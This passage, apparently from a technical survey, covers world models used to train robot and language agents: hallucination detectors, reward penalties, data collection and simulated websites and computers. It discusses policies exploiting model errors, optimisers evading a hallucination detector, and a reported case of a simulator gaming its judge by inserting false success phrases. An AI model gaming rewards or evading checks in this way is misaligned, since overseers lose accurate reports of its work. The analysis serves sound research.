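However, disagreement is measured one prediction at a time. Suppose a 100-step rollout passes through a barrier on step 3 and then continues along a familiar corridor on the other side. The networks may disagree on step 3, but they agree afterward because their predictions are correct for an agent in the corridor. Step 3 therefore barely raises the average disagreement over the rollout, even though the agent could never have reached the corridor that way. The maximum disagreement along the rollout is a better warning sign than the average, but it also fails if all the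 networks make the same mistake at the barrier.

### Learned and built-in hallucination scores

An ensemble of large video models requires a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for warning signs within a single model. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters, built much like Dreamer 4's, on video from 200 simulated tasks. They kept a working simulator for every task so they could check what should have happened.

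They divide the model's failures by the stage at which each arises. In a *perceptual* hallucination, the network that compresses each picture has already encoded the scene incorrectly. It may reproduce an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. In an *action-marginalised* hallucination, the video looks reasonable but hardly depends on what the agent does. In a *scene-diverging* hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

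Three signals serve as predictors, and none needs labels or extra training. The first is round-trip error, which is how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into a picture and compresses that picture again. A code for a garbled scene tends to change. The model makes each prediction by removing noise in small steps, and the second signal is how much its estimate of the finished result still changes in the later steps. The third is the spread among predictions that start from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

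On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with the rollout error had an absolute value of about 0.80. Hansen and Wang also report each signal's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Detecting ignored actions | Detecting diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
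| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Movement while removing noise | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread across random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene, alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

These results are good, but the last row makes them less impressive. For diverging scenes, measuring motion does about as well as any of the predictors and slightly better than the round-trip error. The scores are also aggregated by task, so they mostly show that the signals can identify the tasks on which the model does badly, which is easier than finding the bad moment in one rollout.

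Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, tried to find which parts of a single prediction are wrong. They used an existing world model that represents each scene as 196 patches, and trained a separate network on real transitions only. In training, this network receives the current state and a noisy version of the real next state, and learns which way to move the noisy state to make it valid again. Given a prediction from the world model, it proposes a correction for every patch. The overall size of the correction is the hallucination score, and the patches with the largest corrections are the likely errors. Applying the correction may improve the prediction.

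On two simulated navigation tasks, the AUROC was 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a much simpler statistical detector. A prediction counted as incorrect if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions were incorrect by definition. Correction reduced the one-step error by 6.4% on one task and 3.0% on the other.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 can still miss many bad predictions and raise many false alarms. If the scores of good and bad predictions follow bell curves of equal width, one possible threshold catches 72% of the bad predictions but also flags 28% of the good ones. If false alarms are independent, a correct 14-move rollout would then avoid them all only about 1% of the time.

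MEND also checks only whether *some* action could lead from the current state to the next. If the agent moves left and the model shows it moving right, the score may not rise, because moving right was also possible. Alrasheed and colleagues built a detector that does check the action taken, but it performed no better than chance. They acknowledge a related assumption, that hallucinations look different from real states. In the imagined Doom, such a detector might catch a fireball that vanishes in mid-air, but probably not a monster that never fires, because a room without fireballs looks normal.

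### A detector inside the reward

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector to the training of robot policies. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is trained inside a video model that generates eight frames for every eight actions, while another network estimates from the frames whether the task has succeeded.

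To train the detector, Chen and colleagues had the video model generate clips for recorded actions and compared the clips with the real recordings. They combined this comparison, which covers visual features, depth and motion, with a rating of image quality to give each clip a score. The detector learns to predict that score from the generated clip, the actions and two reference images, so it doesn't need the real recording during practice. On 50 clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99). Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than chance, because the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to have higher quality ratings.

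The detector's score H, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward R for each clip:

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3, a success with H = 0.6 counts as 0.82. A hallucinated *failure* has a reward of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by the penalty factor, so the policy can still learn to avoid a good action because the video model wrongly showed it failing. The training algorithm also subtracts the average reward of a group of rollouts and divides by their standard deviation. If every rollout in the group has the same H, the factor cancels and the detector has no effect on these relative rewards, so it penalises a hallucination only when some rollouts avoid it.

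Chen and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Here are the success rates after 200 training steps, in per cent:

| Tasks | Before practice | Practice without the detector | Practice with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

Without the detector, the method is a reduced form of WoVR, an earlier system, so the last two columns isolate the detector's contribution fairly well. It helped clearly on one group of tasks and did slight harm on another. With α = 1 the Goal score rises to 66.2, but finding that out took trials in the environment. (The paper is inconsistent about this setting. One passage has it chosen separately for each group of tasks, another has it fixed at 0.3 for all three, and the Goal score in the table fits the second version.)

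On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 before practice. The three-attempt lead over WoVR is smaller than one standard error, so it is only weak evidence that the policy is better.

### Training against the detector

Once a detector's score enters the reward, the policy is optimised against the detector as well as the model. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 routes in its model, and an error makes 100 of them look better than any real route. A detector catches 95 of them. If the agent picked a route at random, the detector would cut its risk of picking a false one by a factor of twenty. But an agent that picks the remaining route with the highest score will take one of the five the detector missed, so the detector doesn't help it.

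AUROC and similar measures describe how well a detector performs on a typical sample of predictions, but the optimiser searches for predictions that combine high reward with a low hallucination score. It will find them wherever the model is wrong and the detector misses the error. Confident errors are the obvious candidates. For example, the members of an ensemble of factored models would all make the same wrong prediction about the jammed switch. HaWMPO's detector learned from recorded actions, so its score for any unrecorded action is an extrapolation.

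None of the three studies of hallucination scores tests whether its detector stays reliable under this pressure. Hansen and Wang measured theirs on held-out recordings, and Alrasheed and colleagues didn't connect theirs to a controller. Chen and colleagues trained a policy against theirs but assessed the detector's accuracy separately from the policy. Their success rates are indirect evidence that the detector still worked after 200 training steps. On the Spatial tasks, though, its advantage shrank from 11.6 points after 80 steps to 8.0 after 200, and on the Goal tasks a deficit of 0.2 points grew to 2.4. A policy learning to evade the detector would produce this pattern, but ordinary convergence might too, and the Object tasks show no such trend.

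The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It would measure the detector's AUROC on the policy's rollouts before and after training with the penalty, using the simulator to identify wrong predictions. If the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.6, training has shifted the policy toward rollouts on which the detector can barely distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

Developers can also keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only to flag exploitation. If they use its results to choose among training runs, they are still optimising against it, but picking the best of ten runs is much weaker optimisation than a million updates, so the optimiser's curse is milder.

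### Collecting data where the policy goes

The errors that attract a policy are the easiest to find, because following the policy leads the agent to them. Suppose the maze model contains three false openings, which create routes of 10, 11 and 12 moves when the best real route takes 14. The agent tries the 10-move route, runs into the barrier and records what happened. The 11-move route is then the shortest in the refitted model, and the agent finds on its next trip that this one is blocked too. After three trips, the best route in the model is a real one. There may be dozens of other errors in remote corners of the maze, but they don't need fixing unless they make a bad route look good.

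If the model is a table, each trip corrects one entry and leaves the rest unchanged. Training a neural network on one barrier might also correct the other false openings, or it might introduce errors where the network had been right, so the number of rounds is harder to predict.

This loop can't find errors that make an option look worse than it is, like the shortcut missing from the model in Sutton's changing maze. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore drew about half of each round's new data from the current policy and the rest from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour, and fitted the model to all the data collected so far. "Agnostic" means that none of the available models has to be exactly right. If one of them fits the combined data well, and the exploration data cover the situations that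 a good policy would reach, the loop finds a policy nearly as good as that one.

Exploration data matter even when the model seems accurate. A model that fits the current policy's transitions perfectly can predict that policy's return, but this gives little information about whether a different policy would do better.

### Searching for the model's failures

Instead of waiting for the policy to run into errors, an agent can go looking for them. Hansen and Wang had an agent imagine many possible action sequences, each 32 steps long, and score them by the round-trip error. The agent then began to carry out the sequence with the *highest* score in the real simulator and planned again after 16 steps. They collected 50 episodes per task in this way on ten tasks that the model had never seen, trained the model further, and had a planner use it to choose actions. They compared this with other ways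 of collecting the same number of episodes:

| Source of the new data | Task score (0 to 1) | Rollout accuracy compared with repeating the last frame (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 | −12.5 |
| A robot that does nothing | 0.163 | +0.7 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | +2.7 |
| Search for failures | 0.325 | +3.0 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | +2.8 |
| People playing | 0.362 | +3.9 |
| All of these together | 0.390 | +4.0 |

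Random actions without a model scored 0.118. The search got most of the way to the expert's result without needing an expert. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Data from inactivity and data from random actions each made the predicted video much more accurate, by more than 13 decibels, but lowered the task score. This is another example of objective mismatch. The model learned what the new scenes look like but perhaps not what happens when a robot acts purposefully in them.

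Hansen and Wang also tried a repair that needs no new data. In their collection, the 20 tasks with the most video account for 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least account for 0.7%. Sampling evenly across tasks instead of frames improved rollouts on the 200 training tasks by 0.88 decibels on average. Rollouts on the ten new tasks stayed as bad as before, because resampling adds no recordings of those tasks.

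They conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and their results support this for the tasks they studied. But poor coverage can't fully explain hallucination in every model, because more recordings wouldn't have helped with the swinging door.

A flawed detector does less damage when it guides data collection than when it is used as a penalty in the reward. An agent that seeks out high scores wastes one trip on a false alarm and discovers the mistake, while an agent that avoids high scores never discovers it. But a search guided by a detector still misses the model's confident errors, because they have low scores. Running the current policy in the environment catches these errors if they make the policy look better than it is, so the two kinds of data collection complement each other.

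Both require letting the agent act on its mistakes, which is fine in a simulator but can be dangerous in the physical world, for example when a robot is working at the edge of a loading dock.

### Asking what looks possible

People can often see that a prediction is wrong without trying it out. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a model by showing a person two imagined transitions and asking which is more realistic. The wording matters because a person asked which of two trips through a maze is *better* may well choose the one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

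The answers train the model directly. Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a transition σ. The predicted probability that a person finds σ₁ more realistic than σ₀ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁)))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the agent passing through a wall and 0.1 to the agent stopping in front of it. The formula predicts that a person will choose the stop with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), about 11%. When the person chooses it, training shifts probability from passing through the wall to stopping. RENEW asks about the cases where an ensemble disagrees most, and measures the disagreement again after each round.

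Bhamidipaty and colleagues started with maze models trained on 500 real transitions per network and added 1,600 answers. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Maze | Before | Questions chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 by 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 by 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

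Choosing the questions well also preserved what the model had already learned. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers to evenly chosen questions made the model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it.

A program that knew the true dynamics, not a person, answered these questions, and it never made a mistake. People would be slower and less reliable. Still, collecting 1,600 answers from a person is practical, since at five seconds each they would take a little over two hours. To learn a model from scratch, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million answers to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions, although on one sliding puzzle the model trained on answers did far better. At the same speed, a million answers would take 58 days without a break. Each answer conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a recorded transition shows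 the whole next state.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't train a policy in the repaired models, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the repair stopped any exploitation. A 10-by-10 maze has at most 400 pairs of cell and move, so 97.2% accuracy leaves up to 11 wrong predictions, down from about 50. One wrong prediction beside the goal could be enough to mislead an agent. The method is also weakest against errors on which the ensemble agrees, since it rarely requests feedback on them, and it depends on a person being able to see the errors. It's easy to see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but much harder to judge by eye whether a cart on ice should roll 5 cm or 10 cm. A person who has never used the control panel also has no reason to expect switch 3 to jam.

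## Training robots and language agents in generated environments

RENEW relies on a person to judge whether an imagined transition is possible. A robot that practises in generated video produces far too many frames for a person to check, so developers use a second network to judge from the frames whether the robot has completed its task. The policy depends on two learned models, one that predicts what happens next and one that judges success, and either can be wrong. Language agents that practise on simulated websites have the same problem, and a single language model often serves as both models.

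### Practice inside a video model

Vision-language-action models, the kind of robot policy that HaWMPO trains with its hallucination score, usually start by imitating demonstrations, which limits them to what the demonstrations cover. Reinforcement learning could take them further, but it needs a great many attempts. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, move the attempts into generated video. A rollout has these steps:

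1. The policy receives an image and an instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and chooses a short sequence of arm movements.
2. The video model receives the recent images and the movements, and generates the next few frames.
3. The judge, a small image classifier, estimates the probability that a generated frame shows the finished task. If the probability is at least 0.5, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
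4. The policy continues from the generated frames.

The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each rollout against the average of its group, as HaWMPO's does. If two out of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO makes the actions in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely.

Jiang and colleagues built the video model from Wan2.2, a five-billion-parameter generator normally steered with text, by replacing the text input with the arm's movements. To limit drift, they always give the model the first frame of the episode along with the four most recent ones. During training, they add a little noise to the recent frames but not to the first, so that the model learns to work from its own imperfect output, a technique similar to one used in Dreamer 4. On one group of simulated tasks, removing the first frame raised the image error of 512-frame rollouts from 0.091 to 0.133. This error measures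 how different two images look, but not whether the gripper is holding anything.

### Two ways to get a false success

Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a banana. A real gripper would miss it. But the video model was trained on many similar movements that ended in a successful grasp, so it shows the banana rising and landing on the plate. The judge correctly classifies the video as showing a banana on a plate, and GRPO reinforces a movement that would fail on a real robot.

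In another rollout, the video correctly shows the banana landing on the rim of the plate, about to roll off. The judge accepts the frame because the banana overlaps the plate in the picture. The error is in the reward, not the world model, so a policy that learns to drop bananas on the rim is reward hacking. The policy that misses the banana is exploiting the world model.

The training algorithm cannot distinguish these two errors, but they need different repairs. Training the video model on new recordings can correct it so that it shows the first grasp missing. Those recordings don't improve the judge unless someone also labels which attempts succeeded and retrains it. A developer can measure the judge's errors on real recordings with known outcomes. To measure the video model's errors, the developer can generate video for recorded movements and have people compare the generated outcomes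 with the recorded ones. The judge also needs a test on generated frames, because a classifier that works well on camera images may fail when frames are blurred or objects change shape.

The judge has to be very accurate because it checks each rollout many times, and one false acceptance is enough to count a failed attempt as a success. If it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 frames of failed attempts, and these errors were independent, it would accept 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or about 40%, of failed attempts lasting 512 frames. Real errors tend to cluster in similar frames, which lowers this figure for ordinary rollouts, but a policy can learn to produce the frames that the judge wrongly accepts.

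Jiang and colleagues also tried a judge built on a larger vision-language model, which scores progress from 0 to 10 based on four consecutive frames. The policy learned faster at first, though it performed about as well in the end as with the small classifier. But rollouts took roughly three times as long, so they kept the small classifier.

### Shorter rollouts and a second round of data

False successes become more likely as a rollout gets longer. Suppose the video model generates eight frames at a time, and each group of eight has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the decisive grasp comes after 320 frames, only 67% of rollouts (0.99⁴⁰) reach it without a serious mistake. If the rollout starts 16 frames before the grasp, 98% do.

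WoVR therefore starts some of its rollouts from *key frames*, recorded moments shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail. The video model receives the first frame of the recording and the last four frames before the key moment. Jiang and colleagues set one time index for all recordings of a task, based on when the starting policy usually fails. This resembles MBPO's short rollouts from real states, but it concentrates practice on the hard part of the task. GRPO, as they use it, also divides by rollout length, so each step of a short rollout counts for more.

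The first video model learns only from recordings of the starting policy, so key frames don't prevent distribution shift as the policy improves. Jiang and colleagues therefore pause the training once, run the improved policy in the environment, refine the video model on the new recordings and then resume, a method they call PACE. It is close to a single round of the loop that Ross and Bagnell proposed, with data from both an older policy and the current one.

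Before the update, their training curves could show the success rate in the video model rising while the success rate in the environment lagged behind. After the update, the two rates were more consistent. One would expect a growing gap like this if the policy were starting to exploit the model, although a lag doesn't show that success in the environment was falling.

### Simulated results

The main tests use LIBERO, which has four groups of ten simulated tasks. The policies had first imitated either a single demonstration trajectory or the full set. These are the success rates in per cent:

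| Training after imitation | One trajectory, all groups | One trajectory, long tasks only | Full set, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 |
| GRPO in the environment | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 |
| WMPO, an earlier video-model method | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 |

Every method that trained further had 2,500 real trajectories per group of tasks. WoVR used 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one. The methods did not have equal numbers of practice attempts, since the video model can generate as many as the researchers' computing power allows. Its pretraining also adds knowledge from outside the 2,500 trajectories.

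The comparison with GRPO in the environment is also a weaker test than it looks. GRPO learns from fresh attempts and doesn't keep reusing old ones, so it uses a small amount of real data inefficiently. Jiang and colleagues note that methods that reuse old data often need less of it, though they can be unstable, but the comparison includes none of them. On Atari, SimPLe's apparent advantage disappeared when it was compared with a tuned replay agent. The table shows that practice in a video model made much better use of 2,500 trajectories than GRPO did, but not how a good replay method would have done.

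Further tests on two of the four groups measured how much each part of the method contributed. The starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Practice in a video model trained on 1,500 recordings of that policy raised the rate to 75.8%, and using 2,500 recordings of the same policy raised it only to 77.5%. When the last 1,000 recordings came from the improved policy instead, the rate was 82.5%, or 79.7% without key frames. Most of the gain therefore came from practising in this video model at all. With the same amount of data, the second round added 5 points and the key frames added about 3.

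### Two physical robots

Jiang and colleagues also trained policies for two robot arms and tested each on three tasks, with 30 attempts per task. The table gives the number of successes out of 90:

| Training | Franka Panda | AgileX Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46 | 14 |
| WMPO | 58 | 17 |
| WoVR | 72 | 26 |

On the Franka, WoVR's lead over WMPO is more than two standard errors. On the Piper, which has noisier sensing and less stable control, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The two methods barely differ on some tasks, such as opening the drawer, where WoVR succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts and WMPO in 18. The Piper still failed most attempts after training, including 24 of 30 attempts to fold a towel. But with a stronger starting policy, WoVR raised the Piper's average success rate from 34% to 57%.

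The gains over imitation are large enough to show that practice in generated video can carry over to real arms. The physical tests don't include a policy that practised on the arm itself, so they don't show how much performance a policy loses by practising in generated video instead. All six tasks take place on a tabletop, and Jiang and colleagues expect errors to accumulate more in longer tasks and with moving robots.

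### A language model that plays the website

For a language agent, the environment can consist entirely of text. The agent sends a command, a search query or a click, and receives the resulting output or a description of the new page. A language model can write that reply. If c is a description of the environment, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far and a₁ to aₜ are the agent's actions, the model f produces the next observation:

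ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Simulating a terminal is difficult for a language model because its only record of the files is the conversation. If the agent deletes a file in its third command and lists the folder in its thirtieth, a real terminal reads the disk, but the model has to work out from the earlier text that the file is gone. It also can't work out facts that the text never mentioned, such as what a particular shop has in stock.

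Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well this works. They had GPT-4o act in several text environments, and trained small language models on the records to predict each reply. Two measures matter here. *Next-state accuracy* is the share of replies that match the real one exactly, after a real history. For the *consistency ratio*, an agent first acts in the language model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the environment. They divide the success rate of the replays by the success rate of the same agent acting in the environment directly. The results below are for a model with seven billion parameters, and the ratios are averages over seven agents:

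| Environment | Next-state accuracy (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld, a science laboratory | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop, an online shop | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench, single calls to software tools | 48.9 | – |

A second small model had a ratio of 0.76 on WebShop, so "about 70%" is a fair summary there. Accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. TextWorld can describe the same state in many ways, so exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors. In WebShop, the model predicts most pages correctly, but it often gets the search results wrong because they can vary so much, and a purchase depends on them.

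The 99.9% figure depends partly on information the agent can't see. In ALFWorld, the language model receives a full list of where everything is, including the contents of closed cabinets, so its input already includes what the agent will find on opening one. In SciWorld, it also receives a description of the hidden starting state. Providing this information is reasonable for a simulator that invents its own kitchens, but impossible for a copy of a real kitchen that nobody has searched. The figure also depends on training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt and no special training, reached 77% in ALFWorld.

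The consistency ratio also has weaknesses. It would be 1 if an agent solved 50 tasks in the environment and a completely different 50 after practising in the model, and it can exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in ALFWorld. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore adds a pairwise version, the share of tasks the agent solves in the environment that it also solves in the replay. A replay is also stricter than ordinary use in that it repeats a fixed list of actions, so an agent that would have noticed a wrong search result can't try again.

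Real observations can fix much of the problem. When Li and colleagues started the shop simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator then only has to predict what happens on pages whose products it has already been given. This is the language version of starting rollouts from real states, and it has the same drawback, because it still requires access to the real search engine.

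A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's records is vulnerable to distribution shift. Weaker agents do things that GPT-4o wouldn't, and the simulator predicts the results of those actions badly. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's records gave GPT-4o-mini a consistency ratio of 0.49. When the simulator was trained on the same number of records from four different agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, the ratio was 0.81.

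### When the simulator grants success

In these experiments, the language model predicts both the next observation and whether the agent has succeeded. Li and colleagues report the success rate inside the model and in the replay, so it is possible to see how often the model was too generous:

| Agent and environment | Success according to the model (%) | Success in the replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TextWorld | 100.0 | 69.4 |
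| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TextWorld | 100.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo, SciWorld | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 45.6 | 58.0 |

In the first row, at least 31% of the successes were false. In the last row, the model made the opposite error, counting as failures many of Claude's action sequences that would have worked. None of these agents had trained in the simulator, so they weren't exploiting it. But an agent that did train there would be rewarded for every false success, and would learn to repeat the actions that produced it.

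Li and colleagues ran an experiment closer to optimisation in WebShop, where a purchase ends the episode and can't be undone. Agents tried each purchase in the simulator first and went through with it only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 checks it was only 25.6%. GPT-5 gained 2.3 points with up to two checks and 0.5 with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checking changes the text the agent sees and so shifts its behaviour. The optimiser's curse may also contribute, because an agent with 50 tries can keep proposing purchases until the simulator wrongly approves one. GPT-4o, however, kept improving up to 50 checks.

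Li and colleagues also trained agents on imagined data. They collected 1,000 successful trajectories from the environment and 1,000 from the simulator, and trained the same kind of agent to imitate each set. The two agents did equally well in SciWorld and similarly well in WebShop. The number of trajectories, the agent that produced them and the training procedure were the same for both sets, but the simulator had already learned from 40,000 real trajectories in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. A developer who wanted only 1,000 trajectories would therefore have done better to use real ones. Training a simulator could be worthwhile if it goes on to generate far more data, or if later agents can share it. The imagined set also included any failures that the simulator had wrongly marked as successes, but evidently too few to do visible harm.

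DreamGym, the system described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trains agents by reinforcement learning in an environment simulated by a language model. The model reasons step by step about the likely result of an action, then writes the next state and the reward. It can consult a store of past transitions that starts with recorded real data, and the system keeps generating new tasks that challenge the current agent. According to its developers, agents trained only on these synthetic interactions matched agents that two standard algorithms had trained in the real environment, although the simulator itself depended on the recorded data.

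### Does simulated training beat the real thing?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) claims that training in a simulator can produce better agents than training in the real environment. Its language models simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, websites and phone apps, and they learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real ones. On WideSearch, a benchmark of search tasks, an agent trained in the simulator scored 50.3 and one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6. The score combines how many of the required facts an agent finds with how many of its answers are correct.

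Both agents started from the same model, and the comparison covers the first 60 training steps. For the simulated agent, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of several hundred invented facts. It instructed the simulator never to give a full answer in a search snippet, so that the agent had to open pages and combine what it found. By the end, this agent opened about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5. The agent with the live search engine dropped to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information.

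The comparison therefore varies both the source of the search results and the difficulty of the exercise. A live search engine might have taught the same habit if its snippets had been cut short. It is fair to conclude that a simulator lets developers design harder practice, and that this can matter more than realism. The result comes from the simulator's own developers, and it doesn't show how the agent with the live engine would have performed after longer training.

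Using invented facts keeps the agent from learning false information about the real world, which might happen if it trained on simulated results for real searches. The Qwen Team's larger model scored only 37.8 out of 100 at predicting real search results, its lowest score across the seven kinds of environment. The agent also can't answer questions about a fictional world from memory, so it has to learn to search, and that skill carries over to the real web.

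Fiction doesn't help as much when the details of a system matter. The Qwen Team also trained agents to use software tools such as databases and file systems:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| In the simulator, without special instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| In the simulator, with special instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The instructions described the hidden state of the system, such as the contents of its database, and specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and when it should inject errors. The researchers derived them from recordings of stronger agents solving tasks in real systems. Without this information, simulated practice achieved almost nothing. The quality of the simulator also mattered. On a different set of office and computer tasks, practice with a general Qwen model that had no simulator training changed scores on two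 benchmarks by +1.3 and −0.1 points, while practice with the specialised simulator raised them by 4.3 and 7.1.

The Qwen Team argues that tests in real environments rule out simulator exploitation as the source of these gains. The tests do show that the agents improved overall, but they measure only the net effect, so an agent could have learned some useful habits and some that work only in the simulator. The clearest way to check would be to compare simulated and real success during training, as Jiang and colleagues did for robots.

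The Qwen Team documented reward hacking by the simulator during its training. A language model judged the simulator's predictions, and the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into them, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. This could easily lead to exploitation by an agent, because the simulator then reports success for operations that should have failed, and an agent that trains on its output has less reason to check its work. The team countered the reward hacking by basing part of the reward on exact programmed checks, requiring exact matches wherever the correct output is fixed, and showing the judge only the prediction itself.

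### Letting code enforce the rules

A program can prevent many of these errors. The Decoder's *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore* describes such a design by researchers at Princeton, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania. Ordinary web code tracks what exists and which actions are allowed, and a language model writes the descriptions and dialogue. If a player tries to walk through a locked door, the code blocks the move before the language model writes anything.

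The code also keeps places consistent without storing them. It turns a planet's coordinates into the same number every time and uses that number to fix the random choices in the language model's description. A player who returns therefore finds the planet unchanged.

This protects only what the code covers, so if the language model describes a key on the table that isn't in the code, the agent reads about an object it can't pick up. The researchers built seven demonstrations, including a travel atlas and a card game, but the account includes no test of whether agents learn better in such worlds.

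*Agent World Model* (2026) relies even less on a language model while the agent is practising. A database holds the state, interface code determines what each action does and what the agent sees, and verification code computes the reward. The pipeline has produced 1,000 such environments, and its developers say that their transitions are more reliable and consistent than those that language models simulate. This is plausible, because a row deleted from the database stays deleted for the rest of the episode.

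Prediction errors can't compound in such a world, and its transitions don't count as imagined data under the definition used so far. The agent is much like a chess program that plays against itself, except that the rules it learns from may be wrong. If the generated shop accepts expired gift cards and the real one doesn't, the agent will learn to use them, and more practice in the generated shop won't correct this.

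### Synthetic computers

The successor to this system, WildAWM, generates whole personal computers. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent invent people with jobs, contacts and ongoing activities. For each simulated day, the agent wrote a program that added the person's new files, messages and orders to the computer. The researchers kept a day only if running the program twice gave the same result. The computers also include copies of 15 websites.

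The tasks require the agent to combine websites, software tools and the command line. In one, a technician needs a surge protector for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent must confirm the order in a chat, compare a stock list with two other documents, and put the right product in a shopping basket. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs to find the white one with a digital display. Finally, it must write a note and message a colleague.

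A program checks the final state of the computer against a list of criteria, and the task counts as solved only if all of them hold. Since a language model wrote this checker, Wang and colleagues test it before they accept a task. Different agents make six attempts at the task, three of them with a hint, and the following conditions have to hold:

- The checker reports failure on the untouched computer.
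- On all six attempts, the checker agrees with two judges based on language models, one of which inspects the computer itself.
- At least one attempt succeeds.
- The three attempts without a hint don't all succeed, since the task would then be too easy.
- The inspecting judge keeps to its verdict when the researchers falsely tell it that the opposite is true.

The process yielded 341 tasks, and the coding agent took in an average of about 70 million tokens for each. The researchers trained two Qwen models on 308 of the tasks and tested them on eight outside benchmarks. Both models improved on every benchmark, with the larger model's average score rising from 42.8 to 53.4 and the smaller one's from 21.8 to 30.0.

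Part of this gain came from having the Qwen models imitate 100 recorded solutions by GLM-5.2, a much more capable model, before reinforcement learning. Without this step, the larger model's score rose only to 48.1, about half the full gain. Wang and colleagues also didn't train an agent in real environments for comparison. Their results show that practice on synthetic computers helps on unfamiliar tasks, but not that it works as well as practice in real environments.

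They did test what happens when the checks on the tasks are missing. For this, they generated new tasks with one condition removed at a time and had the smaller model imitate solutions to them. The scores are averages over three outside benchmarks and a set of held-out synthetic tasks:

| Tasks used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3 |
| All conditions met | 31.9 |
| Without the test on the untouched computer | 24.1 |
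| Without agreement between checker and judges | 22.6 |
| Without proof that the task is solvable | 29.3 |
| Without the limit on easy tasks | 26.4 |
| Without the false claim to the judge | 27.9 |

No longer requiring the checker and judges to agree removed nearly all the benefit, even though code still enforced the rules of the synthetic computers. An accurate world is evidently of little use if success is judged unreliably. Some individual results differ from the averages, however. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model trained on fully checked tasks scored 17.2, slightly below the untrained model's 18.2, while the version without the false claim scored 24.1.

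In a separate test on 100 randomly sampled attempts, the finished checkers agreed with the majority of a panel of language-model judges 95% of the time. But the panel could make the same mistakes as the checkers, and the attempts were not selected for fooling the checkers.

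## Retraining a model on its own output

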